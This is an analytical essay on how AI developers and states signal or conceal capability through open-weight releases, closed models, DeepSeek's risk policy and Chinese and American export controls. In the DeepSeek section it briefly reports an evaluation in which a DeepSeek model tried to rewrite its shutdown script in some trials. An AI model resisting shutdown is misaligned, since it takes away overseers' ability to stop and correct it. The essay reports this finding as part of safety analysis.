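Military planners have long faced the same choice. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe it as a trade-off between the political advantage of signaling a secret capability and the military advantage of keeping it effective. They conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they might be able to duplicate it and if the adversary may be unable to develop countermeasures. Exposing a weapon does less harm if the state could replace it, and the weapon will still work if the enemy cannot counter it.

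Earlier work, including Fearon's, focused on crises and wars, when secrecy is most valuable. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains that Green and Long shift attention to long peacetime competitions, in which a state also tries to impress its own public, its allies and uncommitted countries. People tend to side with likely winners, so a display of strength can be worth some loss of military advantage.

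Green and Long's main case is the American effort to find Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to come fairly close to the American coast. As ranges grew, the submarines could have roamed more widely, but they increasingly stayed in protected waters near home, partly because the West was getting better at hunting them. Both governments repeatedly had to reconsider what to show and what to hide.

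The US Navy was secretive for years about how well it could track these submarines. Then in January 1986 its most senior officer, Admiral James Watkins, publicly described a strategy that included sinking them in a war. By then the Navy had less of a secret to protect. John Walker, an American naval officer whom the FBI had arrested the year before, had been selling the Navy's coded communications to Moscow since the late 1960s, and many historians think this is how the Soviets discovered that their submarines were too noisy.

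Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, raise the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to others who copy it. A rival that sees a weapon work knows the approach is worth pursuing, and may be able to build its own instead of merely defending against it. One answer is to show what a weapon can do without showing how it works. Holmes suggests that a navy could disclose enough about a missile to convince others of its range and accuracy while keeping the technical data secret. The navy would get most of the political benefit and give away little that an engineer could use.

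A government can control such a display closely, as the United States did with its stealth aircraft. The F-117 attack aircraft first flew in 1981 and was ready for combat in 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988, when it released a single blurred photograph. Later that month the Air Force showed the B-2 bomber to invited guests in California, who could see it only from the front and at a distance. This hid the engine exhausts, although a magazine hired a small plane and photographed the bomber from above. Foreign officials learned that both aircraft existed, but they could not measure how visible either was to radar.

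In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken uses both aircraft as case studies and argues that too much secrecy is dangerous. A rival that knows nothing of a country's classified weapons may become overconfident, perhaps enough to start a war. Fearon also argued that states can go to war because they misjudge each other's strength. Selective disclosure means choosing what to reveal, how, and when. Mahnken adds that it can aim to confuse a rival or push it into wasteful spending.

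Another of Mahnken's cases, the Homing Overlay Experiment, shows why a rival should be cautious about trusting a display it cannot examine. In June 1984 the US Army destroyed a dummy warhead in flight by hitting it with an interceptor. A decade later, Congress's auditors found that for earlier tests in the series, the Pentagon had planned to blow up the target if the interceptor narrowly missed, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The auditors concluded that this plan did not affect the successful test, but Soviet analysts watching in 1984 could not have known that.

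### Weights give away more than a glimpse

Anyone who downloads K3 has the whole model and can use it, modify it and train a successor on its answers, whereas the guests who were shown the B-2 only saw it from a distance. Published weights are therefore far more convincing evidence of capability than a photograph or a staged test. They also make the diffusion problem as bad as it can be, because a rival does not have to build a copy.

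AI developers can still use Holmes's compromise of revealing the capability while concealing the technical data, but only if they keep the weights private. They can sell access through an API, publish test results or enter a model in a competition. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. It also said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. OpenAI published the proofs, which former medallists had graded, so outsiders could check the answers but learned little about how to build the model.

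A state that wants to impress its rivals with its best model will usually do better to demonstrate it than to release the weights. Observers should therefore be a little more suspicious when a leading state publishes a model's weights, since it has probably decided it can spare that model. They have less reason for suspicion when a trailing state does so, because even its best model may be of little use to the leader.

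Green and Long's two conditions apply reasonably well to AI models. A developer that improves quickly can easily replace a published model, as Z.ai did when it released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. The available countermeasures depend on what the model is good at. Nobody can devise a defence against a model that writes good essays, but defenders who download a model that finds software flaws can use it to find and repair the same flaws. Publishing such a model would remove much of its value to a state that planned to use it for attacks, so the theory predicts that states will be most secretive about hacking capabilities.

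Developers have been most reluctant to publish models with strong hacking abilities. They say this is because criminals would misuse them, but a developer would also withhold such models to keep a military capability secret. A rival therefore cannot tell which motive is at work just from the fact that a developer withheld its best hacking model.

### Closed models in China

China's largest technology companies open some models and keep others closed. Alibaba kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025 and did the same that September with Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters. It was still publishing smaller models in December 2026, when it opened Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, judging by its name, or about an eightieth as many as K3. ByteDance keeps its flagship Doubao models closed, but it published a 36-billion-parameter model named Seed-OSS in August 2025. Meinhardt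 and colleagues note that Baidu has opened some but not all of its flagship models.

An observer who looked only at the weights these companies had published would underestimate them. But closed models are not secret ones. Foreigners can often buy access to Qwen Max and test it over the API, even if the results are less reliable than tests of downloaded weights. The order is

best published model ≤ best model on sale ≤ best model in the laboratory.

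A rival can test the closed models a company sells access to and measure how much stronger they are than its open ones. Only the gap between those closed models and the company's unreleased ones stays hidden. Governments that worry about hidden Chinese models should therefore test China's closed models as carefully as its open ones, which CAISI's published reports on China have mostly not done.

Alibaba, like OpenAI, has a commercial reason to charge for its best model, so keeping a model closed does not show that its maker is hiding strength for political reasons. In late 2025 CAISI judged an open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, to be the most capable from China, which suggests that the models Alibaba and ByteDance were keeping closed at the time were not far ahead.

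Chinese companies also keep quiet about the risks of their models. DeepSeek completed an evaluation of its systems' serious risks but did not publish it, according to unnamed sources of the South China Morning Post, whose report DIGITIMES summarised. Experts told the newspaper that Chinese companies are discreet about such results to avoid damaging market confidence, while American companies publish risk reports partly to help them raise money. If the experts are right, American officials who interpret a Chinese company's silence as they would an American company's will misread it.

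### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek was the clearest exception to this pattern because it published all its main models. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which sets out for the first time when it would not publish a model's weights. The summary reaffirms the company's commitment to open weights but treats publishing weights and offering a model through a website or API as separate decisions. A model that DeepSeek approves for its own service will therefore not automatically qualify for open release, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out.

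The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with two reference points, the strongest model that anyone can download and the leading closed models. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out the three resulting levels:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
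|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model but below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, safety measures, tests without outer safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | No publication unless the analysis finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

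*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek rates each area separately and does not count a model's general ranking. A model that was mediocre overall but excellent at hacking could therefore reach L3. The tests are run without outer safeguards to reproduce what people could do with a downloaded copy, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Such safeguards can make a large difference. In an evaluation that Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published in November, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of trials without the company's service-side safeguards and in 12% with them.

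If DeepSeek follows the policy, a foreign analyst will have to interpret its silences in a new way. In the unraveling argument, a state that shows nothing is weak. Under this policy, a DeepSeek model that appears as a service but not as a download may be one that has caught up with the American leaders in a dangerous area. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that DeepSeek's next model is at L3. The company would withhold its weights 90% of the time if it were, and 20% of the time for commercial reasons if it were not. If the weights do not appear, the probability of L3 is

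(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 = 66%.

Withholding the weights would more than double the analyst's estimate that DeepSeek had reached the frontier.

A published model could also become a poorer guide to what DeepSeek can do. If the company considers the risk of a release unacceptable, it may pause the release, substitute another version or remove dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The last two options would give outsiders a deliberately weaker model. Tests of that model would still establish the minimum DeepSeek can do, but the company could already have built a stronger one. Alibaba and Tencent have also announced that they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of open release, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). If one of their future models scores low on hacking tests,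 that may only mean the company deliberately reduced this ability.

The policy leaves DeepSeek a lot of discretion. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not commit the company to publishing its full safety analysis for the strongest models. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy and product teams, among others. DeepSeek could describe almost any commercial decision to keep a model closed as a safety decision, and outsiders could not easily contradict it.

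观察者网, a Shanghai news site, found on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, though users had saved copies. The news site reported no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the document, reconsidering it or responding to an outside objection. Until DeepSeek explains the removal or reposts the document, a rival should treat it as good evidence of how people inside the company were thinking but weak evidence of what the company will do.

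The L3 threshold also depends on how good American models are. As long as DeepSeek trails them in all four areas, none of its models will reach L3 and the strictest rule will not apply. This is consistent with the view that Chinese labs are open largely because they are behind, although DeepSeek's stated motive is safety rather than profit.

### Closed models in the United States

American developers publish models that are plainly weaker than the ones they sell. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It reported that the larger one performed close to o4-mini, a small reasoning model it was already selling. It was also selling the stronger o3, and it launched GPT-5 two days later. Observers in Beijing would therefore have known that gpt-oss was not the best OpenAI could do.

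OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss only after satisfying itself that the model was behind its closed models in the areas that worried it most, biology and hacking. To see how dangerous a hostile user could make it, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at both, and found that it still fell short of o3. Like DeepSeek's policy, this test compared a planned open release with the models already available.

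Ranking countries by their published weights would put China ahead of the United States, although the United States is ahead in overall capability. Holmes compares this to a Cold War illusion described by the strategist Edward Luttwak. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck, in plain view. American ships were better but looked unimpressive because they stored their missiles in silos inside the hull. China's open models are similarly visible, which helps to explain why Chinese AI can appear stronger to the public than it does to CAISI.

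Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 more closely resembles the unveiling of the B-2. Anthropic gave access to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Rival governments learned that the model existed and roughly what it could do, but they could not download it or buy access.

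Evidence from outside Anthropic supported its claim that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, so officials in Beijing had reason not to dismiss the claim as advertising. CAISI's ExploitBench score for the model was far above any open model's at the time. Each software flaw that the partners repaired also gave outside engineers something to examine, so Chinese officials who distrusted an American agency's score could inspect the repairs instead.

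The restricted release fits both explanations for secrecy about hacking. It kept a powerful tool from criminals, and gave American companies and their allies several months to strengthen their defences while China went without the tool. Anthropic stated the first purpose, and the second effect would have followed whatever the company intended. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that the best American models are not on sale.

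### The evidence against a large hidden Chinese lead

If American companies hold back models that strong, Chinese companies might too. DeepSeek briefly withheld the early version of R1 that helped to train V3. Every active developer is training a model better than its last release, so it is more useful to ask how much better that model is and how long it stays private.

Several facts suggest that China's best unreleased models are months ahead of its released ones at most. Chinese developers compete hard with each other, and an unreleased model brings in no customers. Z.ai's quick move from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 left little time to keep a much better model in reserve. More than a dozen Chinese organisations are releasing strong models, so hiding the best ones would require all of the leaders to hold back together, even though each would have a reason to release.

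Secrecy also has practical drawbacks. Holmes cites Rear Admiral Bradley Fiske's century-old observation that only an expert user gets the most out of a fighting machine, and adds that a weapon nobody has practised with may disappoint in use. A developer that kept its model secret would lack the millions of users whose complaints and unexpected requests show what to fix.

Computing power is the most important constraint on withholding stronger models. Liang Wenfeng reportedly put China's total at 5% of America's. If that is right, a Chinese laboratory would struggle to train a secret model far better than its public ones. For example, if the largest American training run used 2% of American computing power, matching it would take 40% of China's, and Chinese companies also need chips to serve their customers.

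Liang's figure is an estimate, and he has an interest in the matter because his company wants more chips and he would like Beijing to help him get them. A Chinese executive who wanted to conceal strength would also say his country lacked computing power. But Washington would also take the same complaint as a sign that its export controls are working. The figure would be misleading if China had many uncounted chips. American officials have alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot obtained restricted chips, and if they bought large numbers, there would be more computing power available for hidden models.

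The 5% figure also does not rule out a single secret project. A government willing to take chips from commercial services could concentrate them on one model, and better algorithms could make up for some of the shortage. Such a project would probably leave traces, including missing researchers, large electricity demand and companies that suddenly lacked capacity. Foreign intelligence agencies may look for these signs, but the public record does not contain them.

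The releases are also hard to reconcile with a plan to look weak. If China had wanted Washington to underestimate it, it would not have let its companies publish R1, K3 and GLM-5.3, each of which alarmed American officials or investors. China could still hide a stronger model, but it would already have lost the benefit of appearing weak.

### Estimating the hidden part of the lag

An analyst can combine these judgements into an estimate. Take the published lag of eight months that CAISI found for V4 Pro by comparing released models. Suppose the analyst gives a 70% chance that China's developers are withholding nothing significant, a 20% chance that they have three months of progress in reserve and a 10% chance that they have six. The expected amount withheld is

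0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.2 months,

so the expected lag is 8 − 1.2 = 6.8 months. The probabilities are only illustrative, but the result is not very sensitive to them. Moving ten percentage points from "nothing" to "six months" shortens the expected lag by 0.6 months.

The average lag is useful for some decisions but not others. A defence ministry preparing for the worst plausible case would plan for the 10% chance that the lag is only two months. A trade official assessing whether export controls have worked over several years would do better to use the average.

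This calculation corrects for only one country's secrets. CAISI measures Chinese models against American models that have already come out, and the American developers have unpublished ones too. The full relation is

actual lag = published lag − China's withheld progress + America's withheld progress.

If the best unpublished American model is three months ahead of the best published one, the expected lag becomes 8 − 1.2 + 3 = 9.8 months, longer than the published 8 months. If China is hiding six months of progress, the lag would be five months instead of two. The published lag understates the American lead whenever the United States is withholding more than China, which in this example means more than 1.2 months.

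American developers have often withheld models for longer than that. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, but OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out. Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary described o1 as significantly less powerful than o3. OpenAI did not release o3 to the public until April 2025, almost four months after announcing it. Anyone judging the race in January 2025 by released models would have thought that China had nearly caught up.

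Both corrections could change soon. OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Such pauses would reduce the American reserve if Chinese developers kept going. DeepSeek's policy, meanwhile, could hide Chinese progress from outsiders. If the company reached the frontier in hacking but kept those weights private, tests of its downloadable models would still show a lag.

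## Who is sending the signal: the company or the state

Moonshot AI, a private company, published Kimi K3, and the founders of such companies give mostly commercial reasons for their releases. A foreign government that takes the release as evidence of China's intentions assumes that the Chinese state had a part in it. That assumption is correct only if the state ordered the release, or could have stopped it and chose not to.

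### Direction, knowing permission and indifference

*Direction* means the government ordered or arranged the release. The release is then the government's act, and an observer can ask what the government stood to gain or lose from it.

*Knowing permission* means that officials knew a release was coming, had the power to stop it and let it go ahead. An observer may infer that they thought the benefits were worth the risks, but cannot tell which benefits they had in mind or whether they would have asked for the release if the company had not proposed it.

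*Indifference* means that officials did not know about the release or did not think it worth a decision. An observer then learns about the company but almost nothing about the government's aims.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be restrained or ambitious. If the state directs releases, a restrained one would order a release 90% of the time and an ambitious one 30% of the time. A release would then raise the probability of restraint from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If the state is indifferent, the company publishes 60% of the time whatever the state is like, and the probability stays at 50%. Now suppose the rival sees a 20% chance of direction and an 80% chance of indifference. The probability of restraint after a release is

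(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) / [(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6)] = 0.66 / 1.20 = 55%.

Doubt about who made the decision has removed four-fifths of the change in belief.

The Chinese government can stop almost any company from doing almost anything, but it has not necessarily approved everything companies do. A ministry cannot weigh the risks of a model it has not heard of or has badly underestimated. Foreign officials may still assume that the government has approved whatever companies do.

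### From R1 to GLM-5.3

The Chinese state was probably closest to indifferent about DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Researchers who looked for state direction found no good evidence of it, and Liang Wenfeng's meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release shows only that officials knew of the company. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that R1 showed China was closer to the leaders in AI than many Chinese officials had probably thought. Officials surprised by R1's quality are unlikely to have weighed the danger of giving it away.

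By August 2026, Chinese officials had had a year and a half to think about open-weight releases. Webster argued that Beijing certainly had the means, legal or otherwise, to stop companies from releasing weights. He concluded that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

The argument is sound if officials knew what was coming, and the evidence that they did is stronger for some models than others. DeepSeek V4 was out by April, before any reported talks between officials and companies about limiting such releases. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, at about the time it was taking part in those talks. Moonshot announced K3 eleven days before publishing the weights, and it promoted the model at a conference that Xi Jinping addressed, so officials had notice and time to object. Cheung and Wang report that Dean Ball, a former White House AI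 adviser now at OpenAI, wrote the day after K3's launch that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to have open weights.

GLM-5.3 is a stronger case than any of Webster's three. Z.ai publicly warned about the model's hacking abilities two weeks before it released the weights, so any worried official had time to act, and the release went ahead.

Beijing also intervened elsewhere in the industry. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In June the authorities tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. Beijing blocked the sale of one AI company while letting others give their models away, so it probably distinguished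 between the two, which makes it harder to believe that it was indifferent to the open releases.

When officials knowingly permit a release, their decision shows how they weighed its benefits and risks at the time. The benefits Webster lists are mostly familiar ones, goodwill abroad and help for Chinese companies, which either a restrained or an ambitious government could want.

Permission is better evidence of what officials do not fear. Webster doubts that they expect dissidents to use open models against the Communist Party, because people in China must verify their identity to get online, the state monitors the main platforms, and the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. He thinks cyber threats to China's own interests could change officials' minds. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego also says in Shen (2026), a South China Morning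 Post article, that as open models approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release.

Xi's call for open source in Shanghai does not settle whether the company or the state is sending the signal. Webster points out that Xi offered four views on AI in that speech, the second of which was about risk and keeping the technology controllable. The open-source phrase dates from a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed. Xi endorsed openness in general but did not promise that any particular model would be published.

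### Talks about closing the best models

While companies were publishing these models, officials were discussing limits on them. China's commerce ministry led meetings in June and early July 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to three people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. They discussed whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of the three people said the discussion covered both closed and more open models. One said officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and limiting who could fund AI start-ups.

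The restrictions might apply only to future models, and the sources did not know when or whether they would take effect. The ministry did not respond to Reuters, so the account rests on people whose motives outsiders can't judge. Still, if the sources were right, officials from two of China's main economic agencies were considering limits on open models just before Moonshot published K3.

Chinese legal scholars had already proposed ways to decide which models developers may publish. In May the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the problem that nobody can track published weights, according to Cheung and Wang. Chen Bing proposed his security reviews at the same event as part of a three-tier scheme, in which developers of basic models would only have to file paperwork. Huang Li's proposed list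 of models that developers may not publish includes any whose parameters could help someone find flaws in computer systems, which, read literally, would have ruled out GLM-5.3.

Academics made these suggestions, and a foreign government would have been wrong to treat them as policy, but the setting gave them some weight. By late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience. A rival state that followed the discussion would have been less surprised by what the ministries did in October.

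### The draft catalogue of October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision that would add 40 technologies. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 are in solar power and biomedicine.

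The draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict that of 26 across all three fields. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the banned technologies include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. They also include AI that generates and mutates malicious code.

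Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reported that the draft's restricted class covers models with either 2 trillion or more parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above the size threshold. The restricted class also includes AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws.

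Anyone can check a published model against the size threshold by counting its parameters. Officials have more room for judgement when they apply the test of ability. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws in source code, and a regulator might call that ability world-leading whatever the model's size.

The draft does not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through an API, a website, an app or online software. The commerce ministry explained in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A carried by CCTV News, that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A bank in Brazil could therefore send questions to a restricted model in Beijing without an export licence. Installing the same model on servers in Brazil would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could qualify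 for an automatic licence.

The draft resembles the scheme that Chen had proposed in May, with one important difference:

| Technology | Chen's proposal, May 2026 | Draft catalogue, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic or general-purpose | File paperwork | Mostly free to export |
| Advanced | Export controls and a security assessment | Export licence, automatic for open-source releases |
| Core to national security | Generally no open release | Export ban |

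Chen wanted a security assessment before developers released frontier models openly. The ministries offered an automatic licence instead, and the commerce ministry said such exports could go out almost as soon as the company filed. The draft therefore gives Beijing a formal way to control open releases but makes little use of it for now.

### Whether the exemption covers a first release

The ministries also proposed to exempt technology already in the public domain through open source or academic papers. Xinhua's English report mentions only this exemption, so a foreign reader could easily conclude that China would not control open-weight releases at all.

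Under the commerce ministry's Chinese explanation, technology that is already public falls outside the controls, but making restricted AI technology open source is an export and qualifies for an automatic licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, draws the same distinction. The exemption does not appear to cover a first release, because the weights are not yet public. K3 would be exempt because Moonshot published it in July, but a successor of the same size would need a licence before Moonshot could upload it.

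Companies seem to have understood the rules to cover open releases. The ministries required exporters to start registering transfers of the listed technologies on 16 October, before the catalogue was final, and left each company to decide whether its technology was on the list. A week later, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of several models, including some it had not yet released, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). MiniMax would have had little reason to register a future open release if it thought such releases were exempt, though it may have been overcautious.

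It is less certain how the banned class applies to open models. The ministry promised automatic licences for open-source AI technology but did not say how it would treat a general-purpose model that could also write malicious code. Publishing such a model would presumably be illegal if officials counted it as a malicious-code technology, but a model like GLM-5.3 could still qualify for an automatic licence if they counted only tools built to write malicious code.

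The ministries took public comments until 15 November, and it is unclear whether they have since settled the final text. The interim registration continues until the final catalogue takes effect, and Chinese companies have kept publishing models. But the model that Alibaba opened in December is far below the size threshold, so it does not show how Beijing would treat another model like K3.

### What a licence would reveal

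Even an automatic licence makes it less plausible that the government is indifferent to a release, because the company has to tell it what it plans to release. Officials would have a record of each restricted model before it became public and a legal way to block its release. If the model was then released, the government would have knowingly permitted it, at least formally.

How much an approval reveals depends on how carefully officials review the model. Suppose one restricted model in ten carries risks that China's leaders would find unacceptable if they understood them. The table uses invented approval rates to compare an office that approves nearly everything with one that examines each model.

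| | Automatic licence | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable models approved | 99% | 95% |
| Unacceptable models approved | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that an approved model is unacceptable | 9% | 2% |
| Chance that a refused model is unacceptable | 53% | 64% |

An approval from an office that normally approves everything barely changes the starting estimate of 10%, but a refusal raises it to more than half, because the officials must have had some reason to refuse. Under the October draft, a rival should therefore learn only a little about Beijing's judgement from another open release and a lot from the first refusal.

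However, refusals may be hard to see. If a model never appears as a download, Beijing could have blocked it, the company could have wanted to sell it, or the company could have withheld it for failing its own safety rules, as DeepSeek's December 2026 policy would allow. Listed companies are the most likely to reveal a refusal, since they have to tell investors about events that could affect the share price. MiniMax's notice reported good news, but a similar notice could reveal a refusal.

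Licensing would matter most if a Chinese developer took the lead and still gave away its best model. If China's leaders had examined the model and licensed its release, they would share the company's sacrifice.

The draft is itself a signal, and the state undoubtedly sent it. A report in the state newspaper China Daily, *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), described it as "a clear signal" of China's resolve to protect its security and core technologies while staying open. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thought Beijing was making clear that it could cut off foreign users, though it was not doing so. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

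The ministry's explanation promises extra help with technology exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and this promise reveals more about intent. A government can use licences to reward countries for joining, which it cannot do with published weights because they are equally available to everyone. If Beijing gives members technology that it refuses to others, observers will have evidence that it uses access to AI to build a bloc.

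### What Beijing could infer from American policy

Beijing also has trouble telling whether an American release signals the intent of the company or the state. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, called for leading open models "founded on American values" and argued that they had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, but left developers to decide whether to release their models.

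OpenAI released its gpt-oss models thirteen days after the White House published its plan, but the company had already announced in March that an open-weight model was coming. An analyst in Beijing might still have seen the release as obedience to the plan. The plan is better evidence of what Washington wanted than of why OpenAI acted. It also gave Beijing a reason to doubt that American open models were simply generous, because the White House had openly described them as a source of influence.

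The release of gpt-oss probably was not a case of knowing permission. According to Cheung and Wang, Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. American officials could still have pressed OpenAI informally, but they lacked China's ability to stop a release. Beijing should therefore assign the American government less responsibility for gpt-oss than Washington assigns Beijing for K3.

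The US government acted much more directly in June 2026, when it restricted two of Anthropic's closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On 12 June the Commerce Department barred everyone without US nationality from using the models, including foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries.
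- A day later Anthropic suspended both models for all users, because it could not check nationality in real time.
- On 26 June Anthropic said the government had let it offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies.
- On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the directive, and by the next day Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide.

Mythos 5 remained limited to trusted American organisations in early July, while Anthropic worked with the government on widening access to international partners.

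The directive was a clear case of state direction, and Chinese officials noticed it. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from the Shenzhen government office 深圳市商务发展促进中心, listed the ban on 22 June and its removal two weeks later.

Beijing could reasonably take the directive as evidence that the models were powerful. A company may exaggerate its product's dangers to attract attention, but the government's order cut off American customers as well as foreign ones. Washington may not have foreseen that, so it may have meant to accept less harm than the order caused.

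The directive was weaker evidence of what Washington wanted. Washington might have issued it because it feared misuse or because it wanted an exclusive advantage. Lifting the directive favours the first explanation for Fable 5, because Reuters reported that this followed new safeguards, and a government determined to keep the model from foreigners would not have let Anthropic offer it to the world again. Either explanation fits Mythos 5. Chatham House notes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If that is true, it should worry Beijing far more than the export directive, which lasted less than three weeks.

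Chatham House describes American policy as volatile, and a Chinese analyst would have to consider that the directive might not have reflected a settled strategy. The administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of the company's models. But OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models that month, reportedly at the government's request, so the dispute cannot fully explain the directive.

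Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. The commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in roughly the same weeks as the directive. The overlap does not show that one caused the other, and Beijing had been tightening its control of AI since at least April.

The two governments restricted different things. The American directive stopped foreigners from using the models, even through Anthropic's own service. The Chinese draft would let foreigners use restricted models hosted in China but would control the transfer of the technology itself. This suggests that in June Washington was mainly concerned about what foreigners might do with the models, while in October Beijing was more concerned about losing control of its technology. The difference may also reflect the models' capabilities, since Washington was restricting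 a model that was far better at hacking than any Chinese model CAISI had tested at the time.

### One release and several audiences

Even when observers know who decided to release a model openly, they may not know whom the release was meant to influence. It reaches investors, developers, other countries, the home government and the rival state at once, and each has different reasons to care.

MiniMax's registration in October shows how these audiences overlap. The company announced it through the stock exchange, so its first audience was investors. A securities analyst quoted in 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, said many foreign customers had been holding back because of legal uncertainty about Chinese models, so the news could also reassure them. The notice also showed Beijing that MiniMax was following the rules, and gave American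 officials evidence that the Chinese state now kept a record of open releases.

In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that a sender who would lie to each of two audiences in private may be truthful in public, because a lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other. But a sender who would be honest with one audience in private may have a reason to mislead both when they listen together.

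A Chinese developer wants investors and customers to think its model is among the best in the world. But it has some reason to want Washington and Beijing to think otherwise, because Washington might respond by tightening chip controls and a world-leading model could now need an export licence from Beijing. This makes a public boast a little more credible than one made only to investors. The effect is small while licences for open releases are automatic, and foreign testers can check the claim once they have the weights.

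Intent is harder to check than capability, and a rival may overestimate how much the sender was thinking about it. A developer that publishes a model to win customers in Southeast Asia may have hardly thought about Washington. American officials will still look for a message in the release, and may find one the company didn't intend.

Governments also address several audiences at once. While China Daily presented the October draft as a sign of national resolve, the CCTV-linked account told companies that they could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (第一财经, 2026) reports that the same account argued that the ministry had explained what it would leave alone in more detail than what it would control. An American official might have concluded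 from the China Daily article alone that Beijing was tightening control over AI, and from the CCTV-linked account alone that little had changed.

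## How rivals respond, and whether releases calm or speed the race

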